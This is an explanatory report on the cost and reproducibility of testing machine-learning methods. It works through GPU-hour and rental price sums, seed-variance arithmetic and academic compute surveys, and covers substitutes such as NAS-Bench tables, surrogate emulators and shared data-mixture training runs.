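# Testing research methods on large AI models: cost, reproducibility and ways to widen access

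## What it costs to test a method on a large model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, the network takes in text in small pieces called tokens and predicts each next one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. After training, developers usually tune the model further for particular uses, and users direct it with written instructions called prompts.

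Researchers keep proposing better methods for every part of this process. They may propose a new optimiser, the algorithm that does the nudging, or a procedure for choosing hyperparameters, the settings people fix before a run starts. One hyperparameter is the learning rate, which controls how large each nudge is. A data recipe prescribes a data mixture, the proportions in which a developer combines sources of text, such as 70% web pages, 20% computer code and 10% books. A prompt search tries many wordings of an instruction and keeps the one that scores best.

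Theory rarely settles whether a method works, so somebody has to run it. A change that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one, or harm it, so the most convincing test is at frontier scale, meaning at or near the size, training compute and price of the most capable current models. Hardly anyone can pay for that. Most academic researchers cannot pay for a careful test even on models a thousand times cheaper, so they have built substitutes, from stored results to small-scale trials. Conclusions that hold on any of these substitutes may not hold on the real task.

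### Why one run is not enough

Suppose a team trains one model with its new optimiser and reaches a loss of 2.50, compared with 2.51 for the usual optimiser. The new optimiser may be better, or the team may have tuned it more carefully than the old one, had a lucky run, or picked a task that happens to suit it.

To avoid favouring the new method, researchers need to compare it with a baseline, a run of the existing method, and tune both equally carefully. If a team tries forty learning rates for its own optimiser and one for the existing one, the difference in results mostly reflects the extra tuning. Similar mistakes can last for years. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that connects images with text. Researchers at first credited its gains to its training objective, called a contrastive loss. Three years later, controlled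 experiments showed that they had given the objective too much credit.

Comparing two methods takes repeated runs because the results depend partly on chance. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different losses. Let s be the standard deviation of the loss across seeds, and let δ be the true gap between the two methods. With n runs of each method, the standard error of the measured gap is s√(2/n). For δ to be at least two standard errors, n must be at least 8(s/δ)². A gain equal to s therefore needs eight runs of each method, and a gain half that size needs 32. Most gains in a mature field are small, and small gains are the most expensive to confirm.

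Testing a method on several tasks multiplies the cost again. A data recipe that improves a model's answers to school science questions may make it worse at writing code, and researchers can only find this out by testing both.

### A worked sum

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of ten search methods is best at choosing a language model's hyperparameters. Choosing hyperparameters is a black-box optimisation problem, in which the searcher can only try settings and observe noisy scores, for instance by training the model with a learning rate of 0.001 and measuring the final loss. The simplest method tries settings at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a probabilistic model to the past trials and uses it to choose the next one. After a bad result at 0.01 and a good one at 0.001, it will probably try something near 0.001 or in a region it has no information about yet.

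If each of ten methods gets 200 trials, and each search is repeated ten times because searches involve chance, the comparison takes 10 × 200 × 10 = 20,000 training runs. The methods cannot easily share runs, because the better ones choose each trial based on their own earlier results.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the University of Freiburg and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, reports that 100 language-model runs took 3,519 GPU-hours, or about 35 each. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one such chip working for one hour. The runs used A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. At 35 GPU-hours each, 20,000 runs would take 700,000 GPU-hours.

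Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median posted price of $1.94 per A100-hour in November 2026, which puts the experiment at about $1.36 million. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists an A100 at $1.475 per hour in its eastern US regions, for a total of $1.03 million. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists the same chip at $2.00 or $2.40 per hour, depending on its memory, for a total of $1.4 million or $1.7 million.

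Researchers who can tolerate delays can pay less by using spot capacity, which the provider may take back at any moment. Sarı finds a median spot discount of 46% for chips of roughly this generation, which would lower the total to about $730,000. This works only if each run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that point in training. A run that saves one every hour loses at most an hour's work when the provider takes back the chip.

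A cheaper design could compare three methods instead of ten, with 50 trials and three repeats. Its 450 runs would take about 15,750 GPU-hours and cost about $31,000, the size of a modest grant. But by the formula above, three repeats can separate two methods only if the gap between them is at least 1.6 times the noise between repeats, so this design would detect a large improvement but miss most smaller ones.

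The sum is also low because the models in *ScAn-Bench* have only 16 million to 1 billion parameters, and many of the runs are short. Fully training Pythia-1B, a 2023 research model with a billion parameters, takes about 1,730 A100-hours according to measurements by Khandelwal and colleagues, which costs $3,400 at the November price. Twenty thousand runs of that length would cost $67 million. These figures cover only one collection of text, and checking the result on three would triple the cost.

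### What researchers have to spend

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed academics about the computing resources one person or project could use, rather than those a whole department owned. They circulated the questionnaire for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in inter-university Slack channels, and 50 researchers at 35 institutions responded, about 60% of them PhD students.

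The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents had four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers and relied on machines their institution owned. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with those machines at three out of five or lower. One respondent complained of waiting two to three days for a slot. 41% said their cluster could not join several machines together for one job, which limits the size of the models they can train. Only 17% reported pretraining (training from scratch on general text), even for models below a billion parameters.

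The survey is more than two years old, and its sample was small and self-selected, with 50 volunteers who answered a link on social media. People with strong feelings about their GPUs may have been more likely to respond. Still, the gap between four GPUs and the total above is so large that sampling error hardly matters. Four A100s running nonstop would take 20 years to deliver 700,000 GPU-hours.

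The same group then estimated how long such hardware would take to train several published models. For each model, they found the largest batch of data that fitted in memory, timed three passes through the network and three weight updates, and extrapolated to the full length of training. They also searched among as many as 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques, excluding any technique that would change the training recipe. On average, the search made training 4.3 times as fast as it was with the default settings. Estimates calculated from the chips' advertised speeds were too optimistic by a factor of six.

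Estimated days to train one Pythia model from scratch, from Khandelwal and colleagues:

| Parameters | 4 × RTX 3090 (desktop GPU) | 4 × A100 | 8 × A100 | 8 × H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

Nobody ran these jobs to the end, and the timing tests used random numbers in place of text, so crashes and other delays in a long run would add to the figures. Pythia-1B originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days, while four A100s could train it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. Cheaper hardware takes much longer. A suitable machine with four H100s, the generation after the A100, cost about $130,000 at 2024 prices and would finish in eight days, while two RTX 3090s at about $4,000 would take 108 days.

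The table covers one run, but a test needs several. The smallest credible comparison, two optimisers with three seeds each, needs six runs. On four A100s, those six runs take 108 days at one billion parameters and almost three years at 6.9 billion.

Buying hardware is cheaper than renting it for anyone who can wait. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a machine with eight A100s costs about $160,000 to buy, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years costs roughly $650,000. Two such machines running continuously for five years would supply the 700,000 GPU-hours for about $320,000 plus electricity and upkeep, but the models under test would be long out of date by then.

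Chips may be unavailable to rent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100's composite rental price falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, and marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

For comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the AI use of the company's median researcher at $2,400 a day at list prices, which would rent about fifty A100s around the clock. This figure covers the use of finished models, mostly to assist with research, and excludes the training runs that those researchers also launch. At that rate, 570 days of one median researcher's AI use would cost as much as the whole ten-method comparison.

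*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In 2021, industry's models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones.

A single training run at the frontier costs more than public research budgets can cover. Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the hardware and energy for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $40 million. They found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, a pace that would take the largest past $1 billion by 2027. Comparing two methods with three seeds each would take six runs, or $240 million at GPT-4's price. No developer would spend that much to compare optimisers, so companies, like universities,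 try most ideas on smaller models first.

### Training, querying and permission

Much research involves no training, but querying a model can also be expensive. Testing ten prompt-search methods, each of which tries 200 prompts on 500 test questions, with ten repeats, takes ten million calls to a model. At 1,000 tokens per call and an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the experiment costs $50,000. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. They are more expensive to test because one rollout, a complete attempt at a task such as fixing a bug, can take hundreds of calls.

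Other questions cannot be answered at any budget, because researchers lack permission or information. Outsiders can use a hosted model, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, only through its developer's service. They can send it prompts, but they cannot inspect its weights, train it with their own methods or stop the developer from changing or withdrawing it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Pythia, and keep them unchanged. But the weights may not be enough. To study a data recipe, researchers also need to know what data went into it, and Khandelwal and colleagues note that very few groups fully release both their data and their models.

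These barriers call for different remedies. Free GPU-hours don't help a researcher who wants to know how a hosted model behaved halfway through its training. A developer's permission does little for someone who cannot afford the queries. A file of stored answers saves users the cost of querying, but it covers only the prompts its makers tried.

### Repeating an analysis and replicating a result

A published result can fail because the analysis or reporting was flawed, or because the finding does not recur in new runs. The first problem is much cheaper to check for, since a second researcher only has to rerun the code on the recorded losses and see whether it produces the same table. This costs almost nothing and catches bugs, arithmetic slips and selective reporting. Testing whether the finding recurs requires replication, which means new runs with new seeds, preferably done by other researchers.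 Replication costs as much as the original experiment.

Shared data lets researchers repeat a search without paying to retrain the models, but the results can look as if the training had been repeated too. Suppose a group trains 200 configurations once each and publishes the losses. Others can then run a search method on those 200 numbers a thousand times and report very small error bars. Those error bars reflect the randomness of the search but not of training, because every search uses the same 200 runs, and a configuration that got a lucky seed keeps that advantage each time. If the original group tuned something badly, everyone who uses its data also inherits the mistake.

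With hosted models, replication may become impossible. Once a developer has withdrawn a model, the stored answers are all that remains of it.

### Substitutes for the full run

The simplest substitute for a training run is a table of stored results, which papers often call a "tabular benchmark". Researchers look up the result for a configuration instead of training the model themselves. One row might record that a network with 12 layers and a learning rate of 0.001 reached a loss of 2.61. The results are real measurements, but the table has no result for a network with 13 layers unless someone trained one.

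An emulator, which many papers call a surrogate, fills such gaps. It is a small model fitted to real runs that predicts the result of a configuration nobody has run. For example, it can use runs with 12 and 16 layers to estimate the result for 13. It produces the estimate in seconds, but the estimate may be wrong, especially for configurations far from those in the data.

Teams can also reduce costs by running smaller trials. Fidelity is how closely a smaller trial approximates the full one. Training on 10 billion tokens is a lower-fidelity test of a recipe meant for 300 billion, and using a model a tenth of the size lowers the fidelity further. A scaling law is a fitted formula used to estimate a model's loss from its size, data and compute. A team might fit one to models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters and use it to predict the loss at 7 billion. Compute is counted in FLOPs, which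 are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The largest language-model runs in *ScAn-Bench* took 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, some 70,000 times as many.

Researchers often judge a substitute by comparing how it ranks a set of configurations with how real runs rank them. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between the two rankings, from −1 if they are exactly reversed to 1 if they are identical. For n configurations with no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a configuration's two ranks. Suppose five configurations have true losses of 2.50, 2.53, 2.60, 2.70 and 2.90, and an emulator ranks them correctly except that it swaps the best two. Two ranks are then off by one, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

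A researcher who trusted the emulator would still choose the wrong configuration. Regret measures this error as the gap between the best result a search has found and the best result possible, in this case 2.53 − 2.50 = 0.03. That gap is negligible for someone weeding out bad learning rates, but too large for someone comparing two good optimisers whose results differ by 0.01. A high rank correlation over a wide range of configurations can come mostly from telling the terrible ones from the decent ones, which is easy. Computing regret requires knowing the best possible result, which anyone can look up in a complete table but nobody knows for a real frontier-scale task.

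## NAS-Bench-101: a table of trained networks in place of training

Neural architecture search is the automatic design of neural networks. An architecture specifies which operations a network applies to its input and how they connect. Searching for a good one is a black-box optimisation problem, like choosing hyperparameters. In each trial, the search algorithm trains a network with one architecture and measures its accuracy.

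The earliest searches trained each candidate in full and took thousands of GPU-days, according to *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019). By 2019 researchers had methods that needed much less computation, but their published results were hard to trust. Li and Talwalkar examined twelve papers from leading conferences that introduced new search methods and found that none gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly. Five released no code for either the search or the final evaluation, and the other seven left out their random seeds.

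The papers had also compared their methods with very weak random-search baselines. On a standard text-prediction task, one tried a single random architecture and another tried eight. Li and Talwalkar gave random search two GPU-days, the same as a leading method called DARTS, and stopped unpromising runs early so that it could try more than 300 architectures. It reached a perplexity of 56.4 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The published figures were 56.3 for ENAS, another leading method, and 55.7 for DARTS. Li and Talwalkar then ran a second version of random search twice with different seeds and got 55.5 and 56.5, a larger difference than the gap between ENAS and DARTS.

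Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, measured how much the search itself contributed to accuracy. For each of eight methods on each of five image collections, they trained eight architectures the method had found and eight random ones from the same set of allowed designs, all with the same training procedure. In 13 of the 40 cases, the method's architectures did worse on average than the random ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the largest gain from searching was 0.69 percentage points, while replacing the plainest training procedure with the most elaborate one gained more than three points. They also trained each of 32 random architectures twice, with different seeds, and about a quarter of all pairs swapped places in the ranking. A better result in a paper could therefore come from a better search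 algorithm, a better training procedure or a luckier seed.

### Training every network in advance

In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) fixed the set of allowed designs and the training procedure, then trained every design in the set. Google Brain and a laboratory at the University of Freiburg collaborated on the project, and Google Brain supplied the hardware.

Every network has an initial layer, nine copies of a small building block called a cell, and a final layer that chooses one of the ten classes. The networks differ only in the design of the cell, which has at most seven nodes, including its input and output, and at most nine connections between them. Every node except the input and output performs one of three operations. A 3×3 convolution combines the values in a three-by-three patch of the image, a 1×1 convolution combines the values at a single position, and 3×3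 max-pooling keeps the largest value in each patch.

Seven nodes in a fixed order allow 21 connections, each present or absent, and each of the five inner nodes performs one of three operations. That gives 2²¹ × 3⁵, or about 510 million, ways to write down a cell. Many of these have no path from input to output or have too many connections, and many others describe the same computation with the nodes in a different order. Removing the invalid cells and the duplicates left 423,624.

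The researchers trained each cell's network for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images, and repeated each length three times. This produced about 5.1 million trained models and took more than 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Each length has its own runs because the learning rate falls to zero by the end of a run. Twelve epochs into a 108-epoch run, it is still high, and the accuracy at that point is a poor guide to the final accuracy. For every run, the table records the training time, the number of parameters and the accuracy on three sets of images: the training set, a validation set that a search may use, and a test set reserved for the final score.

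NAS-Bench-101 trained every network with the same hyperparameters, chosen for their average accuracy on 50 random cells. A cell that needs a different learning rate therefore gets an unfairly low score. To estimate the effect, the paper used a smaller dataset that covered every combination of design and hyperparameters. In that dataset, the ranking of designs under shared hyperparameters had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their ranking when each used its own best hyperparameters. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because the smaller dataset contains two-layer networks that do not process images.

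### A search by lookup

A search algorithm submits a cell and a training length, such as 108 epochs, to the table. The software checks that the cell is valid and finds its row by computing a code that is the same however the cell is written. It then picks one of the three stored runs at random and returns its validation accuracy and training time. If the three runs reached 93.8%, 94.0% and 94.3%, the algorithm may receive 93.8% the first time it submits the cell and 94.3% the next, which imitates the variation between seeds. The lookup takes milliseconds, but the software adds the stored training time, about 2,000 seconds for a typical full-length run, to a simulated clock.

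The search ends when the simulated clock reaches a set limit, and the algorithm keeps the network with the highest validation accuracy. The researcher looks up that network's mean test accuracy and subtracts it from the best in the table, 94.32%. The difference is the regret, so a network at 94.10% has a regret of 0.22 percentage points. Very small regrets mean little, because eleven other networks are within two standard errors of the best one.

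Ying and colleagues ran seven search algorithms 500 times each, for up to 115 simulated days per run. Actually training the networks would have taken more than 900 TPU-years, about nine times the computing time used to build the table. SMAC, BOHB and regularised evolution did best. SMAC and BOHB are forms of Bayesian optimisation, while regularised evolution makes small random changes to good networks and discards the oldest ones. All three began to outperform random search after about 25 networks and reached its final accuracy about five times as fast. Reinforcement learning, which some well-known early searches had used, also beat random search but improved much more slowly than the top three. TPE, another form of Bayesian optimisation, did no better than random search.

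BOHB and a related algorithm, Hyperband, are designed to save time by training many networks briefly and continuing only with the promising ones. This helped less than it usually does, because accuracy after a short run was a poor predictor of accuracy after a long one. Even when the short run was a third as long as the full one (36 epochs instead of 108), the rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.365 among the top tenth of networks.

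Final regret varied about tenfold across a single algorithm's 500 runs, so a study with one run per method could easily have misidentified the best one. The ranking also depended on how the researchers described a cell to the algorithms. TPE overtook SMAC and BOHB under a different description, although those two were still using settings tuned for the original description.

The Freiburg laboratory's AutoML.org post on *NAS-Bench-101* says that dozens of researchers used the table within months, saving more computation than it took to build. Those savings include searches that hardly anyone would have run in full without the table. The stronger case for the table is that researchers who previously had enough computing power for one run of a method could now do 500.

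### What a table leaves out

Ying and colleagues kept the cells small and the training simple so that they could train every network in the table. As a result, even the best one fell short of the state of the art in 2019. Yang and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure to train 214 random networks from the larger set of designs that DARTS searches, and those networks averaged 97.03% accuracy.

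The DARTS set has more than 10¹⁸ designs. NAS-Bench-101 covered about 4,000 designs per TPU-year, and at that rate the DARTS set would take some 240 trillion TPU-years. A complete table is impossible for a setting such as the learning rate, which can take any value within a range.

Some search methods, such as ENAS and DARTS, cannot use the table because they rely on weight sharing. They train one large network that contains every allowed design as a part, and judge each design by how well its part performs with the shared weights. The table contains only the results of training each design separately.

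Two later tables support these methods. NAS-Bench-1Shot1 (2020) takes three subsets of NAS-Bench-101 that fit inside a large shared network of this kind, the biggest with 363,648 designs. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) explains, researchers still have to train the shared network, but they can then look up results for the designs it ranks highest. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), by Xuanyi Dong and Yi Yang, uses a simpler cell in which four nodes have six connections and each connection carries one of five operations. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, each with results on three image collections. Almost any search algorithm can use this table, but it covers far fewer designs than NAS-Bench-101.

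### Filling the gaps with an emulator

Four years before NAS-Bench-101, Eggensperger, Hutter and colleagues (2015) proposed a method that does not require a complete table of results, in *Efficient Benchmarking of Hyperparameter Optimizers via Surrogates*. They ran several search algorithms on a real tuning problem, recorded each configuration they tried and its result, and fitted an emulator to the records. For one problem, a deep network with 36 hyperparameters, they recorded about 8,000 trials of roughly 15 minutes each, or 2,000 GPU-hours in total.

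The trials used to train the emulator matter as much as the choice of model. A good search algorithm mostly tries good configurations, so the emulator has to be most accurate on those, and past searches provide plenty of data about them. But an emulator trained only on good configurations will predict good results everywhere. Eggensperger and colleagues therefore added trials from random search, which also covers bad configurations. They compared eight kinds of regression model on nine problems. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, ranked configurations most accurately on all nine.

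In *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) applied this method to the DARTS designs. They trained about 60,000 of the 10¹⁸ possible networks on CIFAR-10. Ten search methods chose most of them. The resulting emulator, NAS-Bench-301, predicts the accuracy of any design in the set. The best regression model explained 89% of the variation in accuracy among networks not used to fit it.

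They then compared searches on the emulator with real ones. A real search took 115 GPU-days, while an emulated one took seconds, and the final ranking of the search methods was much the same in both. The results still matched when they tested each method on an emulator fitted without that method's data. They had the resources for only one real run per method, so chance may account for some of the agreement or some of the differences.

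### How an emulator can beat a table

The measured accuracies in a table are noisy, so an emulator's prediction can be more accurate than a table entry. Let μ be the mean accuracy a network would reach over many seeds, and σ the standard deviation between seeds. As an estimate of μ, a table entry based on one run has an expected squared error of σ², and averaging k runs reduces this to σ²/k. An emulator pools information from thousands of similar networks, so one lucky seed has little effect on its prediction. Its expected squared error is b² + v, where b is its systematic error for that network and v is the small amount of noise that remains after fitting. The emulator is more accurate whenever b² + v is less than σ²/k.

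Zela and colleagues tested this on NAS-Bench-101 itself, which has three full-length runs of every network. They treated the first run as a one-run table and also fitted an emulator to it, then used both to predict the mean of the other two runs. The table was off by 0.45 percentage points on average, and the emulator by 0.34. The figures were almost identical when they used a different run for the table and emulator. The emulator became more accurate than the table once they had fitted it to about 21,500 networks, or 5% of the full set.

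On the DARTS designs, the emulators' advantage over the table was smaller and depended on the kind of emulator. The group trained 500 networks five times each and used the first run to predict the mean of the other four. The table's average error was 0.138 percentage points. A graph neural network, which takes the design's layout as input, had an error of 0.113. Two emulators built from decision trees had errors of 0.133 and 0.151, the second worse than the table's. More repeats would also favour the table, because they shrink σ²/k but do little to reduce b.

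These figures are averages over all networks, but a search looks for the best ones. If an emulator overrates one design, repeating the search will not expose the mistake. An emulator may also give an advantage to search algorithms that use the same kind of model as it does, so Zela and colleagues advise against testing an algorithm only on such an emulator.

Zela and colleagues also showed how an emulator can help researchers choose which long experiments to run. Local search starts from one network, tries its close neighbours and moves to a better one until no neighbour is better. Colin White and colleagues had run it on the real DARTS designs for 11.8 GPU-days and concluded that it did poorly there. Zela and colleagues got the same result in seconds with the emulator. When they let the emulated search run about ten times longer, local search rose from last place, below random search, to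 among the best. They then ran a longer search with real training, which confirmed the improvement.

Noise also affects this comparison. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), White, Nolen and Savani removed much of the noise from NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-301, and local search then beat every other algorithm they tried. With the usual noise, it only matched Bayesian optimisation.

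Emulators have another advantage when the settings are continuous. *YAHPO Gym* (2021), a library of emulators for more than 700 hyperparameter problems, argues that a table's fixed grid changes the problem and can bias the results. If a table holds results only for learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01, an algorithm that would have chosen 0.004 must use one of those two. The best setting may lie between grid points, and the table can't show whether an algorithm is good at fine adjustments. HPOBench, a collection from the same year led by Katharina Eggensperger, includes both tables and emulators. Each problem is packaged with the software it needs, so it still runs after other programs on the user's machine have changed.

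### Do the winners keep winning?

Ying and colleagues did an initial check of whether results from their table would carry over to larger sets of designs. They compared random search and two kinds of evolution on the 64,500 cells with six or fewer nodes, then on the whole table, and the three methods ranked in the same order both times. This was an easy test, because the smaller set was part of the larger one and used the same images and training procedure.

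Mehta, White and colleagues (2022), in *NAS-Bench-Suite*, made a much harder one. They put nearly all the available tables and emulators behind one interface, which gave them 25 combinations of design set and dataset, including speech recognition and language tasks. Then they ran five search algorithms on each, with 200 trials per search and ten seeds. Average ranks, where 1 is best and 5 is worst, were as follows:

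| Search algorithm, default settings | NAS-Bench-101 and 201 | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Local search | 1.50 | 3.13 |
| NPENAS (evolution guided by a neural network) | 2.50 | 3.87 |
| Regularised evolution | 3.00 | 2.11 |
| BANANAS (Bayesian optimisation with neural networks) | 3.50 | 2.83 |
| Random search | 4.50 | 3.06 |

A researcher who had tested only on the two popular tables would have chosen local search and dismissed random search, but the two methods performed about equally on the other benchmarks. Regularised evolution had the best overall average, yet it did worse than random search in three of the 25 cases.

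The same thing happened with performance predictors, the models that some search algorithms use to estimate how good an untrained network will be. One called NAO had an average rank of 1.17 on the two popular tables and 4.08 on the rest. Settings that suited an algorithm on one benchmark also often made it worse on another. This weakens the case for tuning a search algorithm on a table before running it on a problem that takes more compute.

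The left-hand column rests on only two sets of designs, so its exact ranks are uncertain. The limit of 200 trials may also have hurt local search, which gained a lot from longer runs in the work of Zela and colleagues. Neither detail changes the main finding that the best method differs between substitutes, even when each is accurate about its own networks. A precise result on one or two substitutes is therefore weak evidence about a new task.

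### Language models and recorded searches

Most of these resources cover small image networks. An early exception, NAS-Bench-NLP (2020), defines about 10⁵³ possible language model designs but includes results for only 14,322 of them, each trained on a small collection of text.

In 2024, Sukthanker, Zela and colleagues extended the approach to larger language models with HW-GPT-Bench. It covers variants of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The variants have up to 1.55 billion parameters and differ in features such as the number and width of their layers. For each one, emulators predict the perplexity, as well as the speed, energy use and memory needs on 13 kinds of hardware. Researchers can use it to test algorithms that search for a good balance between quality and efficiency.

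The hardware figures come from measurements, but the perplexities do not come from training each variant separately. Training thousands of billion-parameter models would have cost too much, so HW-GPT-Bench uses weight sharing, in which each variant inherits its weights from one large trained network. The emulator therefore predicts how well a variant performs with inherited weights, and the variants could rank differently if each were trained from scratch. HW-GPT-Bench varies only the architecture, so it cannot help with choosing a learning rate or a data mixture. Two later projects, BoLT and *ScAn-Bench*, fitted emulators to language-model runs with varying training settings.

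Other researchers have started to use tables and emulators to generate new datasets. Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, released BBO-Pile, a collection of 557,100 recorded searches. They ran each of six search algorithms 30 times on each of 3,095 problems, with 100 trials per search, for a total of almost 56 million trials. Each record lists the algorithm, the settings it could vary, and every configuration it tried, with its result. The group trained no networks, because every result came from a formula, an existing table such as NAS-Bench-201, or an emulator. The searches took about 50,600 hours on ordinary processors.

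BBO-Pile is meant for training models that carry out searches themselves. A model reads the history of a search and predicts the next configuration, much as a language model predicts the next token. An earlier model of this kind, OptFormer, was trained partly on private Google data that outsiders could not use to repeat or extend the work. Klein and colleagues trained models of 2 million to 80 million parameters, and the largest closely imitated the original algorithms on most of the held-out problems. It imitated them less closely on unfamiliar mathematical test functions. Because the models learn only to imitate, they cannot be expected to outperform the original algorithms without further training.

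Two existing collections supply 91% of the problems in BBO-Pile, and both mainly cover conventional prediction from tabular data, which has little in common with training a language model. Where the group needed an emulator, they used nearest neighbours, which predicts a configuration's result from the most similar recorded ones. They chose it because it adds few assumptions, but it was among the weaker methods in Eggensperger and colleagues' comparison. Klein and colleagues warn that its predictions may be inaccurate for configurations far from any recorded trial.

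## Shared training runs for choosing pretraining data

Anyone who trains a language model has to decide how much text to take from each source. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write a data mixture as a list of non-negative shares k₁, …, kₙ, one for each source, that add up to 1. Training on the mixture k gives a model with weights θ(k), and the best mixture minimises L(θ(k)), the model's loss on text held back from training.

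Finding the best mixture is another black-box optimisation problem. Five sources with shares in steps of 10% allow 1,001 mixtures, and 17 sources allow more than five million. Training a model like Pythia-1B once on each of the 1,001 mixtures would cost about $3.4 million at the November 2026 price. Many developers use each source in proportion to its size, which costs nothing and is a strong baseline, though it rarely gives the best mixture.

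As a compromise, researchers usually compare data mixtures on small models and use the best one to train the large model. This works if the mixtures rank in the same order at both sizes, and checking that requires large training runs as well as small ones. Several groups have paid for collections of runs and published them. Some released only the measurements, while others released the trained models or everything needed to repeat the training.

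### An emulator fitted to 472 runs

In *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025), Yen, Siah and colleagues trained 472 language models at Columbia Business School, each with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained every model on a random mixture of five sources: Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange, computer code, scientific papers and books. They used two collections of general web text only for testing.

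They then fitted an emulator to the results. Its inputs are the five shares, the model size and the number of training steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Its outputs include the loss on each of the seven kinds of text and the scores on three sets of questions. They fitted it to 422 runs chosen at random, and it explained at least 95% of the variation in every measure among the other 50 runs.

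That figure partly reflects differences in model size and run length. Larger models and longer runs reach lower losses whatever the mixture, so an emulator can explain much of the variation without capturing much about the effects of mixtures. A test with the model size held fixed is more informative. When Yen and colleagues fitted an emulator to half of the billion-parameter runs, it explained only 66% of the variation in the loss on code among the other half. Adding the runs with 700 million parameters raised this to 95%, and adding still smaller models made no further difference. Small runs therefore help predict the results of large ones, but most of the benefit in this test came from models nearly as large as the target.

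The group used the emulator to test a form of Bayesian optimisation that chooses a mixture, a model size and a number of steps for each trial. It relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method uses these predictions to calculate each trial's expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. It then divides the expected improvement by the trial's cost. Suppose a full run of the largest model has an expected improvement of 0.010 and costs 200 units, while a run of a model a tenth of the size has one of 0.004 and costs 20. The expected improvement per unit of cost is 0.00005 for the large run and 0.0002 for the small one, so the method starts with the small run.

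In these emulated searches, the method found the best configuration 2.6 times as fast as a version of Hyperband combined with Bayesian optimisation, and 3.3 times as fast as random search. Both of those methods had to train every model at the full billion parameters. Random search also had to train each model to the end, and its whole budget covered six runs. Much of the gain may therefore come from using small models, and a random search that could also use them would have been a better baseline.

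The emulator also predicts that the best mixture for some kinds of text changes with model size. If real models behave this way, a mixture tuned on a tiny model will be somewhat wrong for a large one. But errors in the emulator could produce the same pattern, and the only way to find out is to do more training runs. The paper gives the length of its own runs as 196 steps in one place and 20,000 in another. The two figures would agree if 196 is the number of measurements, taken about every hundred steps.

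### Looking up real runs

Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, released a table of results from real training runs rather than an emulator. The 460 runs are fine-tuning runs, in which a finished model trains further on examples of instructions and good answers. The examples come from 17 datasets, and each run used a different mixture of 200,000 examples. The group trained a 500-million-parameter model on 256 mixtures, a 3-billion-parameter model on 128 and a 7-billion-parameter model on 76. Their introduction mentions more than 900 runs, but the breakdown by size adds up to 460. The runs took 13,119 A100-hours in total, or about $25,000 at the November price, and anyone can now search the results for free.

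The search method of Chen, Ouyang and colleagues resembles that of Yen and colleagues, but it varies only the mixture and the model size. It starts almost entirely with runs of the smallest model and moves to larger ones as it narrows the choice of mixture. Using the table, it found the best of the 76 mixtures for the largest model after about 5,650 minutes of simulated training. The best competing method took more than four times as long. They also tested it on an older table of pretraining runs from the RegMix project, with models of 1 million, 60 million and 1 billion parameters. It needed 7.7 units of compute there, while competing methods that trained only the largest model needed 45. RegMix had not published its training times, so these units assume that compute rises in proportion to model size.

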